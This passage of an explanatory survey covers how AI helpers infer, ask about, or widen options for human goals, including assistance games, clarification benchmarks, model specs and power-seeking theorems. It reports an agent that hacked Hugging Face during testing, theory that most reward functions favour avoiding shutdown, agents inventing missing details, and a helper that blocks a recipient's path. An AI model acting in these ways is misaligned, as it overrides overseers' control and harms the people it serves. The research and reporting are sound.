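The maximum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and the other sum is what the two players actually earned. The fraction $\alpha$ is $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.8 per round, the algorithms guarantee an average of at least about 0.51 in the long run. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

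Regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to $T^{1/2}$, and 4 times as many rounds are enough.

These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, one that plans for both players and rarely changes its policy, so that the helper has time to adapt. The helper must see the reward after every round, but a helper that serves people often has no such score. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. The paper proves that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

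### A person without a single utility function

All these games assume that the person has a utility function for the helper to discover. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that uncertainty about which utility function someone has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. An assistance game can represent only the first. The helper's probabilities over $\Theta$ always add up to 1, so it assigns zero probability to the possibility that none of the functions applies, and no observation can change that.

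Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If he was right, the function the helper is trying to estimate doesn't exist. Designers who choose a model that assumes it exists are then making a claim about values that behavioural data cannot justify.

A helper that assumes a single utility function mistakes a gap for a tie, as in the holiday example. If someone picks law half the time and philosophy the other half, the helper grows more certain that the two are tied. It then has less reason to consult the person about a choice that people usually think should be their own.

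The objection is only as strong as the claim that the values in question can't be compared. Spizzirri says that Berlin's critique shows the utility assumption to be false, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a disputed philosophical position. Spizzirri still credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, and accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tasks under outside supervision, which presumably include opening doors for someone with a box.

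Benavoli and colleagues adapt the game to people with several utility functions. They first show what happens if the helper assumes there is only one. Suppose someone has two utility functions and has to choose between options that the functions rank differently. They weigh the functions slightly differently each time, so their answers vary. The person is perfectly rational and looks unreliable only because they are forced to choose. The helper mistakes the variation for random errors and, if it has no uncertainty, never defers to them.

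In the rebuilt game, people can say that two options are incomparable, and each outcome has a list of values, one per utility function. The helper treats one outcome as better only if it *dominates* the other, for example if the utility functions agree that it is better in the way described earlier. In the career example, the helper can get a lawyer the raise, but it can't move a philosopher into law, because neither outcome dominates.

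Benavoli and colleagues prove that in this game deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the helper is uncertain, which means that no other option is clearly better. They describe the results as essentially equivalent to those for a single utility function, but this one is weaker, because with a single function deferring to a rational person was always optimal for an uncertain helper. In the philosopher's case, moving them into law without asking isn't dominated either, so dominance alone doesn't rule it out.

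The paper proposes that a helper take no action when the options are incomparable. This prevents the unwanted career change, but it also means that the helper does nothing when people find decisions hardest. In some of these cases, such as an emergency, choosing not to act also has consequences.

The repair has other drawbacks. Several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, so the helper stays uncertain for longer, and Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer more often. They don't measure the increase, because their simulations of deferral use a single function. People would also have to report incomparability reliably, and Wang's doubts about the "incommensurable" button apply to that too.

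Spizzirri anticipates this kind of repair and argues that it only postpones the difficulty. When it has to act, a system with several undominated options must still weigh the values, pick arbitrarily, or hand each decision to a person, which doesn't scale. The rebuilt game mostly hands the decision to a person. A careers adviser can reasonably do that, because each client makes few such decisions and wants to make them personally. It would be much less practical for Spizzirri's own example, a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against users' safety.

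## Asking what the person wants

Asking the person is the most direct way to learn their goal, but each question takes some of their time. A helper therefore needs a way to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory compares the best the helper can do now with the best it can do, on average, after hearing the answer. Let $a$ be an action, $u(a)$ its value to the person and $y$ the answer. The value of the question is

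$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

and the helper should ask if $V$ is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose someone tells a travel assistant to book "the early train next Friday". The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to the coming Friday and 0.3 to the Friday after. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing the coming Friday is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If the person always answers correctly, asking first is worth 1, so the question adds 0.6. The assistant should ask unless the interruption takes away more value than that.

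Now suppose the person replies in a hurry and gets the date right only 80 percent of the time, whichever Friday they want. Following the reply is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the question adds only 0.2. The assistant should follow the reply even when it contradicts the guess, because the later Friday then has a probability of $0.24/0.38 \approx 0.63$. If replies are right 70 percent of the time or less, no reply can make the later Friday more likely than the earlier one, so asking adds nothing.

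A question is useful only if some answer would change what the helper does. A kitchen helper has no reason to ask whether the person wants tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle before filling the kettle, because it would fill the kettle whatever the answer.

The value of asking depends on the stakes as much as on the uncertainty. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure the user wants the files deleted. A wanted deletion is worth 1 and leaving the files alone is worth 0. If there is a backup, an unwanted deletion loses only 1, so deleting at once is worth 0.90, asking first is worth 0.95, and the question adds 0.05. If there is no backup and an unwanted deletion loses 50, the assistant's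 best option without asking is to leave the files alone, so the question adds 0.95.

Some answers are useful more than once. If knowing that a traveller likes the quiet carriage improves each booking by 0.2, and the inconvenience of being asked is 0.5, asking is worthwhile by the third trip. *Ask Now, Use Later*, a May 2026 test of eight language-model agents, suggests that agents rarely collect such information. Giving the agents the users' standing rules that they were missing raised their accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Prompting the agents to ask, or even forcing them to, still left them with few of the rules. Language models generated both the users' rules and the tasks, so the accuracy gain could be larger or smaller with real users.

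### Assistants that guess

Since researchers began testing whether assistants ask what a person wants, assistants have tended to guess instead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises the earlier benchmarks. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and this got worse as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to make up missing details that a software tool needed.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies this in programming by removing information from the problem descriptions in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Models had difficulty telling the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. When they did interact with a simulated user, they obtained vital details and performed up to 74 percent better than when working alone, so most of the difficulty was in noticing that something was missing.

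More capable agents still have trouble deciding when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) puts several obstacles, such as missing facts or contradictory instructions, into each programming or database task and gives the agent a tool for asking a human. Models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide when to ask.

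The benchmark also penalises agents that ask about everything. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of obstacles that the agent's questions uncover and the share of its questions that uncover an obstacle. If an agent finds four of five obstacles with 50 questions, these shares are 80 percent and 8 percent, and it scores 14.5 percent.

*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users leave some of their requirements unsaid, mostly when they want information rather than an action. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. Every other model asked in 5 percent or fewer.

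Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Agents that asked about an omitted requirement later met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. These samples are small, but they suggest that agents also have trouble using the answers.

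### Asking about what would change the plan

A good question is about a fact that would change the helper's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can identify such facts. In each of its 43 tasks, the agent has to plan something, such as a delivery route or a staff rota. It receives a request and incomplete records, and before submitting a plan it can question an operator who knows several facts missing from the records.

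Because these are optimisation problems, a solver can calculate how much each fact matters. Every plan has a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss of plan $x$ if the hidden fact doesn't hold, and $\ell_1(x)$ its loss if it does. The value of the fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x), \ell_1(x)\}$$

$\Delta$ is the loss the agent still risks if it chooses the safest plan without asking. It needs no probabilities because it uses the worst case rather than an average, as $V$ does. If one plan is best whichever goal the person has, $\Delta$ is 0.

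In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. That fact has a value of 0.353. Vehicle 2 also has an early return time today, but knowing this doesn't change the best plan, even though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin* and use it as a control. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

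A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a sweet-making task, today's true price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. Asking about the price would only reveal the lower profit sooner.

The value of a fact depends on what the agent already knows. In the rides task, the value of knowing vehicle 1's return time falls to 0.007 once the agent knows the other hidden facts, while the value of knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and ask them in that order.

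Four current models took the test with a simulated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss with full information | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Most of the loss came from plans that nobody could carry out. These made up 58 percent of first plans from GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models, although it planned almost perfectly with full information. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the twins, and this small preference disappeared on the larger problems. On those problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37 percent of the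 facts that mattered.

The last column shows that an agent can recover without asking good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions and improved a good deal once the operator rejected its plans. Outside a test, this method requires the person to check plans and reject the bad ones.

People are also less forthcoming than simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7 percent of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers then adjusted the simulation to behave more like the participants and used that version for the results above.

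The test makes asking harder than usual because the operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" gets no answer. With a real dispatcher, that might be the best first question. The rule is necessary to stop an agent from collecting every fact at once, but the results probably understate how well the same models would do with a colleague who answers open questions.

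### Training models to ask

Models may guess rather than ask partly because of how developers train them. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that training typically rewards a model for its next reply alone. A clarifying question doesn't immediately give the user an answer, so a complete answer based on a guess can receive a higher reward. The paper's method simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the model for the eventual result. In a study with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time users spent by 10.4 percent.

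Later work focused on which questions to reward. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models against checklists of missing or mistaken points, with a simulated user who reveals only what the model explicitly asks for. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then builds the training objective from those measurements. This objective resembles $V$ because it rewards a question for its effect on the task. Tang and colleagues later showed that current models still choose their questions poorly, though nobody outside the companies that built those models knows how much their training used such methods.

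### Stating a preference or showing it

A helper can also ask people to describe their preferences in advance, as they do when they write instructions for an AI agent. Alternatively, people can give the agent a record of their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with real payments.

Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to judge the agent. For each of the 267 people in the analysis, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's earlier choices and another copy the person's instructions. Each copy predicted the new choices. The participants' bonus could depend on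 the predictions of either copy, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions written by Claude from those choices | 73% |

The difference between instructions and choices is statistically solid but small, less than half a question out of 13. Just two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs. The last row suggests that text can convey the necessary information, but that people have trouble writing it down. Claude's instructions were also about six times as long.

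The agent with choices had its largest advantage over the agent with instructions for people whose decisions departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, a person might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which under the theory should not change the preference. Each departure of this kind lowered accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with choices.

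People were poor judges of which method suited them. They had to pick one of the two agents to act for them and guess how many predictions each would get right. Those who picked the agent that had their instructions expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. Those who picked the agent that had their choices were right that it would do better but greatly overestimated by how much. Among people for whom one agent really was better, 56 percent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

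The experiment measures success by later choices, which may favour the agent that learned from earlier ones. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes the safer lottery. The agent that follows the instruction is counted as wrong, although the person might regard the choice as the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that their comparison is harder to interpret when people's choices differ from what they say, for example because of present bias. The savings plan from March is one such case.

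When a person's instructions and choices conflict, the agent's designer has in effect already decided which counts. Ellis and Huang gave agents both, and on questions where the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time.

A helper can ask people to choose between options rather than describe their preferences. "Which of these two trains would you take?" may be easier to answer than "How much do you mind changing trains?" The sweater shoppers also found it easier to state a preference once they had seen examples.

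### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new text, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the person when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection.

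In one example in the new edition, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and the model has access to an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note before ordering. Ordering without saying anything and adding the note without asking are both bad responses. The question takes the user a few seconds to answer and a mistake could put them in hospital, so $V$ outweighs the delay even if the allergy information is probably out of date. As thezvi complains, many of the new examples have obvious answers like this one and give little guidance for hard cases.

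When the stakes are lower, the model can act on an assumption as long as the user can see it. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. This takes less of the user's attention than a question, because the user has to respond only when the assumption is wrong.

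OpenAI also says the model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will later think as a decision they have already made. If a user has told the model not to let them order sweets and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with them first. If they say they want it despite the earlier instruction, the model should order it. But thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that, which is also what the saver wanted in March.

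Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, relies more on judgment. Anthropic says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. It also rejects hedging everything and refusing whenever in doubt. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and because a model trained on a narrow rule may draw a bad lesson from it. Anthropic gives the example of a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations and comes to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule that Claude must always confirm before acting could plausibly have the same effect. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment makes the model's behaviour harder to predict and check.

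These documents describe the companies' aims. Infobae reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the update followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. An agent can understand a goal and still be wrong about what it is permitted to do in pursuing it, so it may also need to ask what is permitted.

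### The limits of asking

The rule for asking requires a number for how much an interruption burdens the person, and none of these studies measures it. Ask-F1 penalizes every useless question equally, whether it takes the person two seconds or sends them to look through old emails. The burden also adds up, so ten questions at 0.05 each would cancel most of the 0.6 that a perfect answer about the train could bring. Developers can instead train an assistant to stop without asking, which saves the person's attention, but the assistant then learns nothing more about the goal.

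Sometimes the person has no answer. In the train example, asking is useless if replies are right 70 percent of the time or less, and someone who has never thought about tread depth may do no better than that. Tests with simulated users tend to hide this problem because simulated users nearly always answer. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9 percent contradicted the task. Runs with an answer that contradicted the task scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

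The formula for $V$ also assumes that the person had a preference before the helper asked. If the wording of the question creates the preference, as framing effects suggest it can, the reply will match what the person now wants, and the formula will give the question the full value of a perfect answer. The user with the unfinished essay might accept "restrained" because the assistant offered it. A list of options can also leave out the real goal, as when a helper offers tea or coffee to someone who wants to fill a hot-water bottle. An open question such as "what are you trying to do?" avoids suggesting an answer, but it is the hardest kind to answer for someone who doesn't know yet.

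## Widening another agent's choices

People who can't say what they want may still recognise it when they see it. If a helper can't infer a person's goal or learn it by asking, it can therefore make more options available and let the person choose.

Suppose a person in the kitchen wants tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle, and the helper thinks all three equally likely. Each goal needs a different item from the cupboard. Having the right item is worth 1 to the person, and having only the wrong ones is worth 0. Setting out one item is then worth 1/3 on average, setting out two is worth 2/3, and setting out all three is worth 1, so the helper can provide the full value without learning which goal the person has.

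If the helper adds a corkscrew, the menu has four options but is still worth 1, because none of the three goals calls for a corkscrew. A helper that only counts options will treat this as an improvement. It will also choose a tray with tea, coffee, a corkscrew and a whisk, which is worth only 2/3, over a tray with the three useful items, which is worth 1.

Counting also ignores how likely each goal is. If the person wants tea with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1, the tea tin alone is worth 0.8, while the coffee tin and the bottle together are worth 0.2.

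### What a menu is worth

Kreps (1979) generalized this reasoning in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later. If they already knew what they would want, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item, so a menu of tea and coffee would be no better than a menu with just the one they preferred. Someone unsure of their future taste may strictly prefer the menu with both drinks to a menu with either one alone.

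Kreps imposed two conditions on such a person. They must find a menu at least as good as any part of it. And if adding certain items to a menu brings them no benefit, adding the same items to a larger version of that menu must bring none either. He proved that anyone who meets both conditions ranks menus as if by a sum, which Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes in this form:

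$$V(A) = \sum_{s} p(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here $A$ is the menu, $s$ runs over the tastes the person might have, $p(s)$ is the probability of each taste, and $u_s(x)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with taste $s$. Only the best item on the menu for each taste counts.

The sum also covers options that serve several tastes to different degrees. Suppose the person will turn out to be either tired or thirsty, with equal probability.

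| Item | Value if tired | Value if thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 2 |
| Tea | 4 | 8 |
| Water | 3 | 7 |

Coffee alone and tea alone are each worth 6, but a menu with both is worth 9. Adding water to that menu leaves its value at 9, because the person would still choose coffee if tired and tea if thirsty. If the menu has only coffee, adding water raises its value from 6 to 8.5. So the value of an option depends on what else is available, even if the person likes that option. Counting options ranks menus correctly only in special cases, such as when each option serves exactly one taste and all tastes are equally likely and equally important.

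A helper can't work out all the parts of the sum from which menus someone prefers. Suppose an umbrella is worth 10 to someone if it rains, and they think the probability of rain is 0.1. Then the umbrella adds 1 to the value of what they carry. It would also add 1 if it were worth 2 and the probability of rain were 0.5. Sadowski points out that existing models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about them, so a rare but important need looks the same as a common but minor one.

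In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver show that a person's choice of menu and their later choices from it can together identify how likely each taste is and how strong it is, provided the person anticipates their future choices correctly. Ahn and Sarver also describe people who completely overlook a taste they will turn out to have. The first-time boot buyer might be one of these people, since she wouldn't ask for a choice of treads but may want one on her first wet descent.

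Some people prefer a smaller menu, like the saver who wanted the £100 out of reach in April. This preference violates Kreps's first condition. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to allow a preference for commitment. One way to do this is to give an impulsive taste a negative weight, say −0.5, when valuing a menu. Suppose saving is worth 120 to the planner and spending 100, while by the impulsive taste, spending is worth 100 and saving 0. To the planner, an account that only allows saving is then worth 120, while one that allows both is worth $120 - 0.5 \times 100 = 70$.

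### Why most goals favour more options

Kreps's sum needs a probability for every possible taste, which a helper may not have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to do without them. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

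$V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can't change. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can choose one of several rooms to stay in permanently, and the reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1. Its power is 1/2 with one room available, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, so each extra room adds less than the one before.

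This average still depends on how likely each reward function is. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing those probabilities by counting reward functions. For example, an agent might stand between two one-way doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a choice between rooms B and C. All three rooms are equally far away, and only the rooms carry rewards. Every reward function that favours the left door has a partner that favours the right one, made by swapping the rewards of A and B. When one room is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, going right is best in two of the three possible arrangements.

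The general theorem applies when the possible futures after one action contain a copy of the possible futures after another, meaning that swapping certain states would turn the second set into part of the first. The agent must also be able to reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. The first action is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second, whatever the discount factor.

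Exact copies of this kind are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It compares only the states or cycles of states in which the agent can end up, so differences along the way no longer matter. In the plainer wording of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), it is usually better for agents to move to states that give them more options.

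Both theorems assume the agent acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, including imperfect agents such as Boltzmann-rational ones.

Turner and colleagues wrote about the risk that AI systems might seek power. For example, shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one possible future, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Franzmeyer and colleagues build on this research to help other agents. If more options make most goals easier to achieve, a helper can assist with most of the goals another agent might have by giving that agent more options.

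### What the theorem does not say about one person

A recipient who wants to be in room A should go left, even though two of the three arrangements favour the right door. If a helper could unlock only one door and knew nothing about the recipient's goal, it would do better to unlock the right one, but it would then fail every recipient who wanted room A.

"Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each given the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. If room A is the only one with a toilet, people will want to go there far more often than they would if every rearrangement were equally likely. A helper therefore still needs probabilities, because relying on the theorem for a particular person amounts to assuming that all the rearranged goals are equally likely.

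The action that leads to more power isn't always the one most likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state leads to three final states and another leads directly to two of them. The first state has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. But if the rewards are random and independent, going to the first is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a slower route to the two final states they share.

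A helper that adds options without removing any needs neither the theorem nor any probabilities. A recipient who chooses perfectly can't end up worse off, whatever their goal, because they can ignore the additions. Opening the door for the recipient on the grid is close to this case, since the recipient can still stay where it was. The count matters only when the helper has to trade some options for others, as with the two locked doors. Sugden's opportunity criterion leaves many such trades unranked.

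Real recipients may not find the options they have. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with three exits, two of which work only if the agent presses the right button out of an astronomical number. An agent that experiments at random will almost certainly never find those two, so it has more practical power in a state with two obvious exits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes how adding options can also lower an imperfect chooser's chance of getting what they want, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that limits how many options it offers for this reason.

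### Three measures of choice

To train a helper to widen someone's options, designers have to express those options as a number. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three ways to do this. The simplest, *discrete choice*, counts the states in which the recipient could be after $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{DC}^n(s_t) = \big|\,\mathrm{range}(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)\,\big|$$

$S_{t+n}$ is the recipient's state $n$ steps from now, and its range is the set of states with positive probability. Suppose there are six cells on the recipient's side of the wall and eight beyond it. If $n$ is large enough for the recipient to walk anywhere, opening the door raises discrete choice from 6 to 15, counting the doorway as a cell.

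The count treats a state with a probability of 0.001 like one with a probability of 0.5. It is also impractical when there are very many states, or when positions vary continuously. *Entropic choice* uses the entropy of the recipient's future state instead:

$$\mathrm{EC}^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

States that the recipient will hardly ever reach then add very little.

Estimating where someone will be many steps from now takes a lot of computation. *Immediate choice* avoids most of it by looking only one step ahead. If every action has a certain result and no two actions lead to the same state, then uncertainty about the next state is the same as uncertainty about the next action:

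$$\mathrm{IC}(s_t) = H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t) = H\big(\pi(a \mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the recipient's policy. The helper needs only the probability of each of the recipient's actions in the current state.

All three measures can be high even when the recipient controls nothing. For example, they can be high on the floor that slides the recipient to a random cell, where empowerment would be zero.

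### Keeping the helper's own movements out

The grid's full state includes both agents' positions, so a helper rewarded for the entropy of the future state could increase its reward by making its own position unpredictable.

Suppose the helper can either stand still on the switch or wander at random among four other cells. While the helper stands on the switch, the recipient is equally likely to step through the door or stay put, which gives 1 bit of entropy. If the helper wanders, the door stays shut and the recipient can't move, but the helper's own position contributes 2 bits, so the helper would get more reward by wandering.

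Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by measuring the entropy that remains once the helper's actions are known:

$$\mathrm{EC}^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A^{\text{helper}}_{t:t+n-1}, s_t)$$

$A^{\text{helper}}_{t:t+n-1}$ is the sequence of actions the helper takes over the same $n$ steps. In the example, standing on the switch still gives 1 bit, but wandering now gives 0, because knowing the helper's actions also reveals its position.

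Conditioning on the helper's action also keeps the helper's randomness from being counted as the recipient's choice. A helper could open one of two doors at random and carry the recipient through it. The recipient's future position would be uncertain only because the helper's pick was random, so once the helper's action is known, no uncertainty is left to reward.

### Training the helper

In the grid experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the recipient to get the apple, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. They then froze the recipient's policy and trained the helper. At each step, the helper's reward was the estimate of the recipient's choice, and it received nothing when the recipient got the apple. With $C$ standing for whichever measure of choice is in use, the helper learns to maximise

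$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t)$$

The designer has to set two numbers that are easy to confuse. The horizon $n$ is how many steps ahead the helper looks when it assesses the recipient's options in the current state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much weight the helper gives to its assessments of later states. For example, a helper with $n = 1$ and a high $\gamma$ plans far ahead, but its aim is for the recipient to be able to reach many different cells in one step.

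### The door and the dead end

In the door scenario, a helper with a long horizon and a high discount factor learned to stand on the switch, and the recipient reached the apple. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper learned nothing useful and the recipient failed.

With a short horizon, the cells beyond the door don't count until the recipient is almost at the door, so the helper gets no reward for opening it earlier. If the helper needs five steps to reach the switch, a discount factor of 0.1 reduces the reward for opening the door to $0.1^5$, or one hundred-thousandth, of its value.

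In the second test, Franzmeyer and colleagues left the door open and moved the apple to a dead end that the recipient could reach alone, so the helper only had to not get in the way. With a high discount factor, the helper kept out of the way when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short, it stood at the entrance to the dead end and blocked the recipient from the apple.

The helper was maximising its reward correctly. Suppose the recipient stands in an open room, just outside a dead-end corridor three cells long, and the helper counts the cells the recipient can occupy one step later. In the open, the count is 5, for the recipient's own cell and the four next to it. The count is 3 in the first two cells of the corridor and 2 in the last. If the helper blocks the corridor, the recipient waits outside with a count of 4, which is higher than it would be anywhere in the corridor.

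| Helper's behaviour | Count at each step | Discounted total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted total, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, … | 24.7 | 5.3 |
| Blocks the corridor | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, … | 40.0 | 4.4 |

A far-sighted helper gives up one cell now to keep the recipient out of a place where it would have few options for a long time. Lowering the discount factor would prevent this blocking by making the helper more short-sighted, but it would also stop the helper from walking to the switch in the door scenario.

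A longer horizon solves the problem in both scenarios. If $n$ is large enough for the recipient to walk out of the corridor and across the room, being at the far end no longer reduces the count, but blocking the corridor does, because the recipient can no longer reach the cells inside.

Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the blocking as a failure that depends on these settings, and say that their objective is not strictly guaranteed to serve the other agent's reward. It is hard for a designer to know when the horizon is long enough. On a small grid with a visible apple, it is easy to see that the helper is blocking the recipient, but a designer who doesn't know the goal could watch the same run and conclude that the helper was keeping the recipient out of a trap.

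### Foraging and tag

The next experiment used a larger grid with several apples, and two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained two agents together with a shared reward, then froze one of them and made it the recipient. They used immediate choice because long-range estimates required too much computation here.

They first checked whether immediate choice goes up when the recipient is doing well, by pairing it with two different partners.

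| Partner | Recipient's immediate choice | Recipient's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| Cooperates | 55.3% | 94.3% |

The difference is large and in the right direction, but it comes from comparing only two partners. It doesn't show that a helper that raises immediate choice will also raise the reward, since some ways of raising immediate choice may not raise the reward.

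Training a new helper on immediate choice alone was a better test. The recipient eventually did about as well with this helper as with one that had received the foraging reward directly, and far better than with one that moved at random. The helper had learned to join the recipient at the apples, although it received no reward for collecting them.

This success depended on detailed knowledge of the recipient. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward directly from the recipient's policy, so that estimation errors wouldn't affect the result. The helper had no access to the recipient's goal, but its reward was based on exact probabilities for what the recipient would do next. Outside a simulation, a helper would have to estimate these probabilities from observation, and it would see most situations only a few times.

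In the third environment, pursuers chased the recipient around an open arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues added three helpers, again rewarded them for the recipient's immediate choice, and penalized them slightly for leaving the arena. The helpers learned to protect the recipient. The pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers were absent, moved at random, received only the penalty, or received the recipient's own reward.

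Helpers did better without the true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the true reward arrives only when a pursuer catches the recipient, whereas immediate choice changes at every step and so gives the helpers much more to learn from. If so, the advantage is in training, and helpers with the true reward might catch up given enough time or a better algorithm.

### A recipient who knows what it wants

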